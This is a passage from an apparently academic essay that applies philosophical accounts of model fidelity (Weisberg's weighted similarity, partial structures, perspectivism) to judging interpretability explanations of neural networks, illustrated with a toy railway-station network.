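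Limiting the scope is legitimate as long as the researcher also stops making claims about westbound trips. "The network uses its stored order on eastbound trips" deserves its score of 1, but giving the same score to the original sentence would be misleading because that sentence also covers westbound trips. The timing also matters, because a researcher who removes whatever failed after seeing the test results can give almost any explanation a perfect score, as long as at least one part of it is true.

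An explanation can also score 1 if the westbound features stay on the list but have zero weight. Weisberg distinguishes this from leaving them off the list in his reply to the philosopher Wendy Parker. She had argued that if features outside the modeller's interest are never on the list, zero weights are unnecessary, and if they are on it, then not every feature on the list is important, as Weisberg had said it was. He answers that the choice of target determines the list and the kind of modelling determines the weights. The difference matters for explanations of a network because a researcher who narrows the scope asserts nothing about westbound trips, while one who uses zero weights still asserts something false about them, though the error doesn't lower the score.

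The same explanation's score also depends on the weights given to whole terms, which vary with the modeller's aim. If the aim is a fully accurate model, all six terms count, and the score is 0.57. In what Weisberg calls how-possibly modelling, the aim is to find any mechanism that could produce the target's attributes, so only shared attributes and extra attributes count, and the score is 5/5, or 1. In minimal modelling, as Fang reports it, the aim is to find the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. The terms that count are shared mechanisms, extra attributes and extra mechanisms, and the score is 3/(3 + 0 + 3), or 0.5.

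The formula gives different scores to the original claim and the second researcher's six-entry lookup table, although the two had the same IIA. Scoring the second explanation requires one more feature, "uses a lookup table for eastbound predictions", with a weight of 3, which the explanation has and the network lacks. The explanation shares only the westbound table with the network and misses the three features of the eastbound procedure, so its score is 3/(3 + 3 + 8), or about 0.21. The original claim stays at 0.57, because neither it nor the network has the new feature. But this ranking depends partly on how the list divides each procedure into features. The eastbound procedure has three rows with a total weight of 8, whereas the westbound procedure has one row with a weight of 3. Someone who thought both directions mattered equally would need to change the weights.

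Hesse's neutral analogy has no term in the formula, which requires every feature to be either present or absent. A researcher who hasn't run the westbound tests can still calculate a range. If the stored order also drives westbound predictions, the explanation shares all its features with the network and scores 1. If a lookup table drives them, the explanation scores 0.57. Unlike a single number, "between 0.57 and 1" would show readers how much of the claim is still untested.

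### Is any score available for the asking?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea of explaining things by similarity. Weisberg summarises two of his arguments. One is that calling two things similar only labels a relation that nobody has analysed. The other is that similarity is too easy to find, since for any three objects there is some respect in which two of them resemble each other more than either resembles the third. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, no pair is the most similar until someone decides whether colour or shape matters. W. V. O. Quine went further and called the concept of similarity "logically repugnant".

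Toon shows that similarity means little if any shared feature counts. The printed letters "D.N.A." and the DNA molecule are both smaller than 5 cm and both contain carbon, but nobody would use the letters as a model of the molecule. Similarly, the researcher's explanation and the station network both involve exactly four stations, but so does every false explanation of the network.

The formula is a good answer to the first argument. It breaks similarity down into features that are either shared or not, and Weisberg notes that Quine and Goodman had asked for this kind of analysis. He also accepts part of the second argument. Until its terms are specified, he says, the formula describes infinitely many possible relations, and at least one of them almost certainly holds between any model and any target. Context has to narrow the choice. In a mature science, background theory may show which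 features deserve the most weight. Where theory is weak, Weisberg expects reasonable people to disagree, though he thinks choosing weights is still partly an empirical matter of finding suitable means to an end.

Interpretability is a young field with little settled theory, so its researchers will often be in the second position. The formula is then more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. If one researcher scores the claim about the stations at 0.57 and another at 1, they can compare their lists and see that they agree about every fact and differ only about scope. Goodman's worry applies again if they choose the list after seeing the results, because then the score no longer tests anything. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the account also needs a rule that researchers fix the features and weights before they test.

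### Which features a purpose needs

Parker's main complaint was that Weisberg had explained the wrong thing. She distinguished three questions he might have been trying to answer: what relation makes successful models successful, what relation generally holds between models and their targets, and what underlies scientists' judgements of similarity. She thought his account best fitted the third. She wanted an account of which similarities a model needs for a particular purpose, and which are enough.

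Weisberg replies that his account addresses all three questions. The formula with nothing filled in describes the general form of the relation. The modeller's construal supplies the context on which success depends. Scientists often judge similarity without stating their grounds, but they can state them when they disagree, so he describes the relation in terms of features they can identify.

This reply explains how the parts of his account fit together, but it doesn't resolve Parker's complaint. The modeller chooses the weights, so a score can't show that they were the right ones. Suppose an engineer wants to know which answers will change if someone deletes the direction that stores the order. The engineer needs to know that the order drives eastbound predictions and that a table drives westbound ones. An explanation with only those two features would be enough, but under the equal term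 weights above it would score 6/11, or about 0.55, slightly less than the claim that is wrong about westbound trips. The formula gives the right ranking only if the engineer already knows which features the purpose needs and changes the weights to match.

Omissions raise a similar problem. If all six terms count equally, a complete copy of the network scores 1, although it explains nothing. The modeller can avoid penalising omissions by setting γ and δ to 0, which raises the score of the researcher's claim from 8/14 to 8/11, or about 0.73. But then the statement "the network stores the order of the stations" scores 3/3, or 1, because everything in it is true. A useful explanation lies somewhere between the complete copy and this statement, and only its purpose can determine where.

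James Nguyen makes a related criticism, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A similarity view counts every idealisation (a deliberate distortion, such as treating a city as a perfect grid) as a misrepresentation, and so has difficulty explaining how idealisations can help scientists learn about a target. A modeller can give a distortion little or no weight, but this only stops it from counting against the model, and the formula still doesn't include any benefit the distortion brings.

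### Weighing features one at a time

Weisberg's formula requires a separate weight for each feature, and the weight of a set is the sum of the weights of its members. Tversky's original theory allowed a weight for every possible combination of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the five features in the table would need 32 weights, and a list of 20 would need more than a million. Weisberg introduced the restriction because he wanted scientists to be able to work out their weights if asked.

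Parker objected that the importance of one feature can depend on which others the model shares. In her example, a modeller wants to predict a quantity C to a certain accuracy. The model can underestimate another quantity A and still succeed if it overestimates a third quantity B by enough to compensate, so neither error is good or bad by itself. Weisberg answers that the modeller should give a high weight to C, the goal, and low weights to A and B, which are only means of reaching it. He concedes that a modeller may sometimes have to consider several goals together. In those cases, he suggests, the modeller could relax the restriction or combine tightly connected features into one.

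The station example shows why the second suggestion is useful. A third explanation might be that the network stores the order along one direction but never uses it. This explanation shares two features with the network and misses two others, so it scores 5/(5 + 6), or about 0.45. That is not far below the original claim's 8/14, or about 0.57, but the third explanation is almost no help in predicting the effect of an intervention. If we combine the first three rows of the table into a single feature with a weight of 8, "stores the order along one direction and uses it for eastbound predictions", the third explanation's score falls to 0/11 because it lacks this feature, while the original claim's score stays the same. However, the researcher has to notice that the three rows belong together.

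Fang raises a more basic objection, that scientists often judge a model as a whole. He describes a model of gas exchange in leaves with five connected quantities, including the nitrogen in the leaf, the rate of photosynthesis and the concentration of carbon dioxide inside the leaf. Biologists tested it by adjusting its free parameters together until its predictions of how the quantities vary with one another matched the measurements as closely as possible. They then calculated the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one that remained if the model were right. It was 0.45, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so they accepted the model. They did not check and weight its features one by one. Fang concludes that Weisberg's formula wrongly treats a model as a collection of independent items rather than an organised structure.

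Fang goes too far in claiming that if a modeller gives a high weight to one quantity in the leaf, the others must have high weights too, because they influence each other. A cause can matter less to a modeller than its effect. A plant breeder may care a great deal about photosynthesis and regard the other quantities only as means of predicting it, which is the answer Weisberg gave to Parker.

Fang is right about how scientists test models, and interpretability research follows the same pattern. Each swap in an IIA test compares the whole algorithm with the whole network, so a failed swap doesn't show which feature is at fault. A list of features works well for recording a fault once researchers have found it, but they usually have to test the features together to fill in the list. Fang allows that similarity may guide scientists while they build a model, even if they test it another way.

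### What it takes to share a feature

The formula assumes that a model either has a feature of the target or doesn't. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers three possible accounts of what this means.

The first is that the two features must be identical. This is too strict, because nearly all models contain approximations. Suppose a real network stored the four stations as 0.1, 0.9, 2.2 and 2.9. An explanation that placed them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would be a good description, but it would share none of these values.

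The second answer is that the features must be close enough. Weisberg defended a version of this against Parker, whose example was a scale model of San Francisco Bay. She found it odd to say that the model and the bay share the feature of having a Froude number (a measure of how water flows) within 0.1 of the bay's, and more natural to call the two numbers similar. Weisberg replied that features can be ranges. If the bay's number is 1.0, the model shares the feature when its number lies between 0.9 and 1.1. He added that any measured value is already a range, because it has a limited number of decimal places.

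Deciding how wide the ranges should be is difficult. The noisy network picks the station with the next higher reading, so its eastbound answers stay correct as long as every reading is less than 0.5 away from its whole number, which keeps the readings in order. But the researcher can work out this range only because they already know how the network uses the readings. Khosrowi finds the same circularity in models of financial markets. Economists have no theory that tells them how accurately to set, for instance, the speed at which traders learn, and the knowledge they would need to set the range is part of what they hoped to get from the model. Defining a range as close enough whenever the model succeeds wouldn't help either, because shared features are supposed to explain why models succeed, and under that definition they couldn't.

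The third answer is that the features must be similar enough. This works for features that scientists describe in words, such as the T shape of a junction between strands of DNA. But as a general definition, it explains the similarity of models by the similarity of their features, so Goodman's complaint about unanalysed labels applies again.

Khosrowi keeps Weisberg's formula but treats it as a measure of how much a model and its target share, and he concludes that sharing must mean different things for different features. Categories may have to be identical, quantities close, and loosely defined qualities similar, while complex structures may need a mapping that preserves their relations. This account fits the station table well. Whether the network uses a lookup table is a question about a category, and whether it stores the order is a question about structure, since the order of the readings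 has to match the order of the stations. Whether the order lies along one direction could be a matter of degree, because a real network might store most of this information along one direction and the rest elsewhere.

Khosrowi admits that his revision doesn't tell scientists where to set the limits when they know little about the target. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over economists because they can find some of the limits by experiment. They can raise or lower B's reading in small steps on an eastbound trip and note when the network's answer changes. The range they find for this reading doesn't depend on whether their explanation is right, but it holds only for the answers they chose to watch.

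## Fidelity as preserved structure: the model-theoretic account

Khosrowi would use structure-preserving mappings only for some shared features, but the model-theoretic account defines all fidelity in terms of them. On this account, a model is faithful when relations among its parts correspond to relations among its target's parts. The name comes from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic that studies which statements are true of which arrangements of objects.

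The account covers both kinds of fidelity. The model can be a researcher's explanation, with the network as its target, or the network's own representation, with the world as its target. The station examples mostly concern the second case, because the even spacing misrepresents the railway.

### Structures and mappings

A structure is a set of objects U together with a set of relations R among them, and logicians write it as ⟨U, R⟩. For the railway, U could be the four stations and R could contain only the relation "before", meaning further west. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a structure in this sense leaves out what the objects and relations are like in themselves. The objects are placeholders, and a relation is just the list of cases in which it holds. "Before" is the list (A, B), (A, C), (A, D), (B, C), (B, D), (C, D). Four runners with the relation "finished ahead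 of" have the same structure.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f between all the objects of two structures that preserves every relation in both directions:

R(x, y) if and only if R′(f(x), f(y))

Let f pair each station with its reading in the network, and let R′ be "lower than". B is before C, and B's reading, 1, is lower than C's reading, 2. Neither relation holds in reverse. The condition holds for every pair, so the readings and the stations are isomorphic with respect to order.

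Few scientific models that simplify anything meet this standard. Newtonian models of the solar system treat the sun as a perfect sphere, and some models in statistical mechanics contain infinitely many particles. A complete match is sometimes impossible, and *Morphisms (Should Be) Everywhere* (Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann, 2025) gives maps as an example. Gauss proved that no flat map can keep all distances on the earth's surface in proportion, so a mapmaker must either get some features right at the expense of others or accept moderate distortion everywhere. Explanations of networks face a simpler obstacle, because thousands of activations in a network cannot be paired one to one with, say, four positions in an explanation.

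A homomorphism is less demanding. Several objects may go to the same object, and the relation has to carry over in one direction only:

if R(x, y), then R′(f(x), f(y))

Suppose the railway sells tickets by zone, with A and B in zone 1 and C and D in zone 2. The function from stations to zones preserves the relation "no further east than". It loses the order of A and B, but a simplification is supposed to leave out some detail.

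For structures with operations, the condition becomes f(a · b) = f(a) ⋆ f(b). Combining two things and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating them first and then combining them. Logarithms satisfy this condition because log(xy) = log x + log y, which let people use log tables to replace multiplication with addition. The test for causal abstraction has the same form, since it requires two routes from an intervention to a result to agree.

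A homomorphism can also lose all information about the stations' order. If the whole line were a single zone, the function from stations to zones would still preserve "no further east than", but every station would map to the same zone. The existence of a homomorphism is therefore weak evidence of a good fit until someone specifies which relations it has to preserve and which distinctions it may drop.

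### Partial structures

These definitions assume that each relation either holds or fails in every case, but scientists often don't know which. Irene Mikenberg, Newton da Costa and Rolando Chuaqui introduced partial structures in 1986 to deal with incomplete knowledge, and da Costa, Steven French, Otávio Bueno and James Ladyman later turned them into an account of scientific models. French (2003), in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, divides each relation R into three sets, which don't overlap and together cover every case:

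- R₁ contains the cases in which the relation holds.
- R₂ contains the cases in which it fails.
- R₃ contains the cases that are undecided.

Suppose a researcher has tested "before" in the station network by checking which of two readings is lower, but only for neighbouring stations. R₁ then contains the ordered pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, D). R₂ contains their reverses and the four pairs of a station with itself, since no reading is lower than itself. R₃ contains the other six pairs, such as (A, C) and (D, B).

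A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f that matches the decided cases:

R₁(x, y) if and only if R₁′(f(x), f(y))

R₂(x, y) if and only if R₂′(f(x), f(y))

If R₃ is empty on both sides, this is ordinary isomorphism. Because the three sets cover every case, a pairing that matches the first two must also match the third. So the partly tested readings are partially isomorphic to a record of the railway with the same six gaps, but not to the railway itself, where A definitely comes before C. To compare the readings with the railway, researchers need a partial homomorphism, a weaker relation that Bueno, French and Ladyman also use. It requires only that cases in R₁ map to cases in R₁′ and those in R₂ to cases in R₂′.

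French's main example of undecided relations is Bohr's model of the atom. In this model, an electron can remain in certain "stationary states". Classical mechanics describes its motion within a state, and quantum theory describes its transitions between states. The two conflict, since classical physics implies that the electron should radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus. French places the stationary states in R₃ because physicists had not yet worked out what relations held of them. He can then say that the model, though inconsistent, represented a system with classical and quantum features and a poorly understood idea at its centre.

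Partial structures also need their own notion of truth, because many statements about them are neither true nor false. Da Costa and French call it quasi-truth. A statement is quasi-true if all the undecided cases can be settled in a way that makes it true, without changing any decided case or contradicting anything else that scientists accept. The completed structure has no gaps, so statements about it are true or false in the ordinary logical sense. *Science and Partial Truth*, a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this the "Tarskian" sense, after the logician Alfred Tarski.

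In the station example, each of the six undecided pairs can go either way, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to complete the relation. Half of them put C before A, so "C comes before A" is quasi-true, and so is "A comes before C". This looks absurd only because we know that "before" is transitive: if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. If the researcher adds transitivity to the accepted statements, only one of the 64 completions is left, and "C comes before A" is no longer quasi-true. Quasi-truth is compatibility with current knowledge, so it is much weaker than truth when little is known.

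### Undecided and known to be wrong

Da Costa and French link the three sets with Hesse's positive, negative and neutral analogies. R₃ corresponds well to the neutral analogy, but R₂ is a poor match for the negative analogy. The pair (B, A) is in R₂ for both the readings and the railway because B doesn't come before A in either, so the two sides are alike in this respect. In a negative analogy the two sides differ, so the case belongs to R₁ on one side and to R₂ on the other.

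The even spacing produces disagreements of this kind when the objects are the three gaps between stations and the relation is "longer than". On the railway, the gap CD is 6 km and the other two are 1 km each, but in the network every gap is 1. The table shows all the comparisons between different gaps, before and after a researcher measures the network's spacing.

| Comparison | Railway | Network, spacing not yet measured | Network, spacing measured |
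|---|---|---|---|
| CD longer than AB | holds | undecided | fails |
| CD longer than BC | holds | undecided | fails |
| AB longer than BC | fails | undecided | fails |
| BC longer than AB | fails | undecided | fails |
| AB longer than CD | fails | undecided | fails |
| BC longer than CD | fails | undecided | fails |

Before the measurement, the network's readings could still have been 0, 1, 2 and 8, which would match the railway in every row. The measurement showed that the first two rows are errors. More research can settle an undecided case in the representation's favour, but not one that researchers already know is wrong.

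The account has no good way to describe these errors. A researcher could get a perfect fit by leaving "longer than" out of the comparison, but that would hide the errors. Putting the two cases back into R₃ would misstate what the researcher knows. The remaining option is to say that no partial isomorphism exists when each gap keeps its own reading, which is correct but doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. A network with readings of 0, 6, 7 and 8 would put the long gap at the wrong end of the line and get four of the six comparisons wrong instead of two, but the result would be the same. Counting the errors would distinguish the two networks but would also bring back the problem of choosing weights.

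The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same criticism in general terms: partial structures can handle a relation that a model omits, but it remains unclear how they handle distortion. French addresses the challenge from idealisation in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, which defends the wider approach that includes partial structures.

One possible defence comes from French's discussion of pictures, which draws on the philosopher Malcolm Budd. Viewers of a black-and-white drawing don't conclude that the things in it are colourless, because they understand that the drawing doesn't indicate colour. A defender could similarly say that the distances between the station network's readings aren't wrong, because the network uses only the order of the readings and the distances aren't part of what they represent. This is a reasonable position, but it depends on how the network uses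 the readings. The list of relations alone can't show which of them belong to the representation.

### Objections to structure as representation

In 2003 Mauricio Suárez attacked theories that reduce representation to similarity or isomorphism, and he summarises his arguments in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*. One argument is that isomorphism has three logical properties that representation in general lacks. Isomorphism is reflexive (every structure is isomorphic to itself), symmetric (if A is isomorphic to B, then B is isomorphic to A) and transitive (if A is isomorphic to B and B is isomorphic to C, then A is isomorphic to C). An engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge, but it doesn't represent itself, and the bridge doesn't represent the graph. The bridge also represents Edinburgh, as an emblem of the city, but the graph doesn't represent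 Edinburgh.

Some structuralists respond by using homomorphisms instead, which don't always run in both directions. This deals with the symmetry problem but not the reflexivity problem, because every structure has a homomorphism to itself. French argues that scientists model one thing *as* another, such as a gas as a system of billiard balls, and that this gives the relation a direction. Bueno and French also accept that representation depends partly on how scientists use a model.

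Suárez's argument from misrepresentation leads to a similar result. If a model had to be isomorphic to its target to represent it, an inaccurate model would fail to represent its target at all, rather than represent it badly. Structuralists can avoid this by saying that a scientist uses the model to propose that an isomorphism holds. If the proposal is false, the model misrepresents its target.

These replies are convincing, but they turn isomorphism into a standard of accuracy, as Giere's later account did with similarity. An explanation of a network needs only such a standard. Reflexivity is harmless here because a network should fit itself perfectly.

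A representation inside a network is a harder case because no scientist assigned it a meaning. Training produced the direction that stores the readings, and its structure doesn't show that it stands for stations, since the order of four runners would match the readings just as well. Real systems can share structure too, as some pendulums and electric circuits obey equations of the same form. To say that the readings are about the railway, we need a further connection between the two, such as station names in the input causing the readings.

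Another objection is that partial isomorphism is too easy to satisfy. Four stations can be paired with four readings in 24 ways. If nobody has compared any two stations, all 24 pairings are partial isomorphisms, including the one that reverses the line. If researchers have compared only A and B, on the railway and in the network, two pairings are left. Once they have compared all the neighbours, only one is left. French would reply that not just anything can be a scientific model, because the appropriate relations have to be in place. The counts support him as long as researchers say how many cases they have decided, since "partially isomorphic" alone could describe any of these three situations.

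The account also needs a target with a structure. To treat a railway as a structure, someone has to choose its objects, such as stations or the gaps between them, and a relation, such as "before" or "longer than". Without limits on this choice, almost any collection with the right number of objects can have almost any structure, a problem known as Newman's objection. Networks are easier to treat as structures than railways are, because their activations are already mathematical objects. But researchers still have to choose whether to use neurons, directions or larger groups of activations as the objects.

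### A structural definition of a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) addresses some of these problems with a definition of "world model" that places explicit limits on the mappings. It defines a world model as a network's internal representation of the state of whatever produced its inputs, and describes it as a kind of homomorphic image of that system. Under this definition, a network can contain a world model without being able to simulate the effects of actions.

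Li and colleagues don't accept good performance as sufficient evidence that a network has a model. A program could predict every state of a tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Their definition therefore concerns what happens inside the network. It uses five sets, which the table illustrates with the station network and one of their own examples, a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews.

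| Symbol | What it contains | Station network | Review network |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the railway and its trains | reviewers and their feelings |
| X | inputs | a station name and a direction of travel | the text of a review |
| Z | activations | the readings and all other activations | the activations of its neurons |
| Y | outputs | the next station | the next character |
| M | the world model | the station's position, 0 to 3 | the writer's sentiment |

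Functions connect these sets. The observation function α turns the world into inputs. The first part of the network, f₁, turns inputs into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns activations into outputs. A modelling function φ₁ goes directly from the world to the world model, and g reads the world model off the activations. The activations contain the world model if the direct route and the route through the network give the same result:

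φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means "after", so the right-hand side means applying the observation function α to the world, then the first part of the network, f₁, and then g. For a train at C, φ₁ gives 2 directly. On the right-hand side, α writes "C" into the input, f₁ computes the activations, and g reads the value along one direction, which is also 2. The readings are about stations rather than runners because α produces the inputs from the railway, a connection that structure alone could not supply.

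This condition would be useless if g and φ₁ could be any functions. A researcher could choose any g, define φ₁ as whatever the right-hand side produces, and claim to have found a world model. A very complicated g could also do the interesting computation itself, so the result would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that researchers specify in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions (weighted sums, as in the simplest probes) or the values of single neurons. For φ₁, it might be functions that a person can understand, such as a human judgement of whether a review is positive, though they admit that this class is vague.

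### Learned, emergent, causal and local

A world model can be trivial even when the functions are simple, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input. Counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some facts about geography and society, so a network that receives these counts may contain this model without having learned it. Similarly, a theorem by Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n dimensions. If the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a simple g can still recover the world model.

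A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could recover it from the output. A network trained to classify the sentiment of a text has to represent sentiment somewhere, so finding that representation is no surprise. "Emergent" doesn't mean the world model appeared suddenly during training.

A world model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. In the strongest version, M determines the entire output. In the weaker version, M determines some aspect of the output. Let h extract this aspect from Y, and let φ₂ compute it from M. The condition is then

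h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

and the aspect must vary, because anything would predict a constant. Radford and colleagues found a neuron in their network that tracked sentiment. When they fixed it at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative text. The neuron determines the sentiment of the output but not the next character, so the world model is causal without being complete.

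A *local* world model satisfies the conditions only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

The first equation concerns fidelity to the world. The second tests an explanation of how the network uses what it represents, so it concerns fidelity to the network. The station network shows how much the results depend on the researcher's choices. Suppose the input and output each have four slots, one per station, with a 1 in the relevant station's slot and 0 in the others, and the researcher allows linear functions.

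| Condition for the stored order | All six trips | Eastbound trips only |
|---|---|---|
| World model | yes | yes |
| Learned | no | no |
| Emergent | yes | no |
| Causal | no | yes |

The order does not count as learned, because a weighted sum of the input slots with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the same numbers as the readings. The order would count as learned if the researcher allowed only single input slots and single neurons, and one neuron happened to hold the readings, because no single input slot takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

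Over all trips, the order is emergent. The answer B can come from A on an eastbound trip or from C on a westbound one, so the reading can't be inferred from the answer. On eastbound trips alone, each answer corresponds to exactly one reading, and a weighted sum of the output slots recovers that reading.

Testing the causal condition requires interventions, because the equation appears to hold on all six ordinary trips even though the reading has no effect on the network's answer on three of them. The next station after A or C is always B or D, and the next station after B or D is always A or C, so the reading predicts which pair contains the answer in both directions of travel. Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on activations that no normal input would produce. If the researcher replaces D's reading with C's on a westbound trip, the equation predicts B or D, but the network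 still answers C. The stored order is therefore a local causal world model that applies only to eastbound trips.

The same definition can wrongly attribute a world model of distances to the network if g has too much freedom. Let M be the number of kilometres from A, which is 0, 1, 2 and 8 for the four stations. No linear function of the readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives these values. But the network might also keep the four input slots among its activations for its westbound lookup table. A linear g could then reproduce the distances exactly by giving those slots weights of 0, 1, 2 and 8. The definition would count this as a perfect world model, although the network has never used the distances. The causal test would reject the model because none of the network's answers depend on it.

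Real networks rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept approximations and let context determine how good they must be. They treat an approximate match as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour, but it can also be evidence for less than that. For example, the best straight-line prediction of the distances from the four readings is −1, 1.5, 4 and 6.5 km. It makes every gap 2.5 km long, yet it accounts for about 81 per cent of the variance in the true distances, mostly because the readings are in the right order.

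### What researchers assume about structure

Philosophers also disagree about whether people discover structures or impose them. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, applies this debate to research on neural networks and distinguishes four positions. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them. Structural idealists hold that people construct them to organise experience and make predictions. Eliminative structuralists believe that only structures exist and that objects are just nodes in them. Non-eliminative structuralists accept that objects exist but think that an object's position in an abstract structure defines it.

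Culcu classifies papers with a decision tree. The first question is whether a paper treats neurons and network features as more than nodes. If it does, the second is whether it regards structure as discovered or imposed, with words such as "uncover" and "construct" as clues. If it regards structure as discovered, the third is whether it takes that structure to be an empirical pattern or a mathematical object. Culcu classified three of the five papers analysed as structural idealism, one as eliminative structuralism, one as non-eliminative structuralism, and none as structural realism.

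Culcu's evidence is too weak to support his or her conclusion that machine learning researchers overwhelmingly treat representations as useful constructions. Culcu studied five papers, chosen partly because they were accessible to a non-specialist, coded them alone and accepts that the sample rules out statistical inference. Interpretability research also contains a clear example of realism in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation, which exists whether or not anyone finds it.

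Another problem is that Culcu classifies a well-known paper by Zachary Lipton as idealist based on Lipton's remark that people want interpretations to serve goals that are hard to state formally. That remark is about what explanations of a network are for, and someone can agree with it while believing that the structures inside the network match real structures in the world. A realist and an idealist could also agree about every comparison in the table of gaps, so knowing a researcher's position doesn't show how well the representation fits.

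## Fidelity relative to a perspective and a purpose

The mechanism, analogy and model-theoretic accounts leave choices to the researcher, such as how much error to allow in rebuilding a component, the weights in Weisberg's formula, or the relations a mapping must preserve. On a perspectival account, these choices are part of what fidelity is. Researchers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful until they have settled what its parts stand for and what they need the explanation for, so two researchers with different purposes can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same explanation. It is difficult to say how much may depend on the purpose, but if everything does, no explanation can be wrong.

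### Claims made from a perspective

Perspectivism about science is the view that scientific knowledge always depends partly on the position of the people who have it, including their instruments, concepts and aims. Giere developed the first contemporary version in 2006. According to *Scientific Perspectivism*, the National Humanities Center's summary of his book, he started from colour vision. He argued that colours result from an interaction between the world and the human visual system, rather than existing in objects.

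Giere thought scientific instruments are selective in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes his example of two brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Doctors choose between them according to what they want to know. Scientists also select features when they build models, so Giere wanted scientific claims to take the conditional form "according to this model, the world is roughly like this." He thought a claim could be true within a perspective, but that it made no sense to ask whether it was true outside all perspectives.

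The tools of interpretability are selective too. On westbound trips, the order of the stations can be decoded from the station network's activations with a probe, but ablating the order changes nothing. Reporting these results as "the network has the order" and "the network doesn't have the order" would seem contradictory unless the report said which tool each result came from.

Michela Massimi defends a version called perspectival realism, which keeps more of the ordinary idea of truth. In a review of Massimi's 2022 book, Potochnik calls it a project to bridge pluralism and realism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimi holds that scientists use a perspective both to make claims by their own standards and to assess claims from other perspectives. For example, Newton and a modern particle physicist would count different measurements as precise, but both have to meet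 a standard of precision. Such standards help scientists find out whether a claim is true, but they don't make it true.

### Which features count, and whether they match

In *Perspectival Realism and Norms of Scientific Representation*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant offers a more exact way to separate what depends on a perspective from what doesn't. He distinguishes norms of relevance, which determine what a model can be about, from norms of accuracy, which determine what would make the model correct. Scientific communities follow both kinds, often without stating them. For the theory that water consists of H₂O molecules, a norm of relevance limits its models to samples of water, and a norm of accuracy requires those samples to consist of H₂O.

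Ruyant's first approximation is that a theory is true if its models are accurate wherever they are relevant:

for every context C, target T and model M of the theory: Relevant(C, T, M) → Accurate(C, T, M)

The norms for relevance and accuracy have to be independent. If scientists counted a model as relevant only where it was accurate, every theory would be true. A researcher makes this mistake by excluding westbound trips because the explanation failed on them. Relevance still needs limits, because if every model were relevant to everything, a theory of optics would be false for not describing combustion.

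Norms of relevance and norms of accuracy could each depend on a community. Fishermen, chefs and biologists sort the same fish into different groups, but what the fishermen believe about each group may still be objectively true. Ruyant calls this combination relevance perspectivism. Music magazines illustrate accuracy perspectivism, since they agree on what counts as an album but rank the year's albums by different standards. Under full perspectivism, both kinds of norms are relative to a community.

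Relevance perspectivism is a good starting point for interpretability. A researcher's purpose may determine which features count, but not whether the explanation and the network share them. Suppose one researcher cares only about the station network's answers on ordinary trips, and another also wants to know what happens when someone swaps the readings. The six-entry lookup table is faithful enough for the first researcher but unfaithful for the second, even though they can agree about the result of every experiment.

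Ruyant himself thinks the prospects for relevance perspectivism are "not very good", because it doesn't explain how incompatible models can both succeed. For example, Euler's model of water has no viscosity and works for large amounts of water away from solid boundaries, while Prandtl's has viscosity and works near them. If the models apply to different situations, an ordinary realist can accept both as partial descriptions, and the idea of a perspective adds nothing. If they apply to the same situation, and accuracy is objective, they can't both be accurate.

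This is a serious objection to relevance perspectivism as a solution to that puzzle, but it matters much less here, because when two explanations make conflicting predictions about a westbound swap, researchers want at least one of them to be wrong. The dependence on purpose is also milder than perspectivism in Ruyant's strict sense, which requires a norm that nobody can state without referring to a particular community, its concepts or its abilities. The choice to count only eastbound trips depends on a purpose, but anyone can apply that rule.

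### The charge of collapse

Critics have argued that perspectivism is a more familiar position under a new name. Anjan Chakravartty thinks it amounts to realism. An instrument may detect only some of an object's features, but that is no reason to think the object has no others, and scientists combine instruments to learn about more of them. He adds that models which seem to conflict may describe how one thing behaves in different conditions. For example, salt dissolves in unsaturated water but not in saturated water, and both are facts about salt.

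Massimi (2012), in *Scientific perspectivism*, discusses two theses that Chakravartty distinguishes. The weaker is that facts independent of any perspective exist, but nobody can know them. The stronger is that no such facts exist, which is a form of relativism about reality itself.

Margaret Morrison argues that perspectivism amounts to instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. Physicists have more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, and most of them are incompatible. One makes successful predictions by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid that obeys classical physics, although physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object. Morrison thinks that someone who calls this model true from its own perspective is only calling it useful.

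Perspectivists have responded in several ways. Gensollen and Jiménez-Rolland (2021), in *Giere's Scientific Perspectivism as Carte Blanche Realism*, accept that Giere was a kind of realist who held that science aims at truth and can claim to have reached it to some degree. Massimi rejects an assumption behind Morrison's argument, that models are valuable because their parts map onto the properties of a target. She thinks many models instead give knowledge of what is possible, impossible or necessary. Hasok Chang, by contrast, accepts that what exists depends on a conceptual framework.

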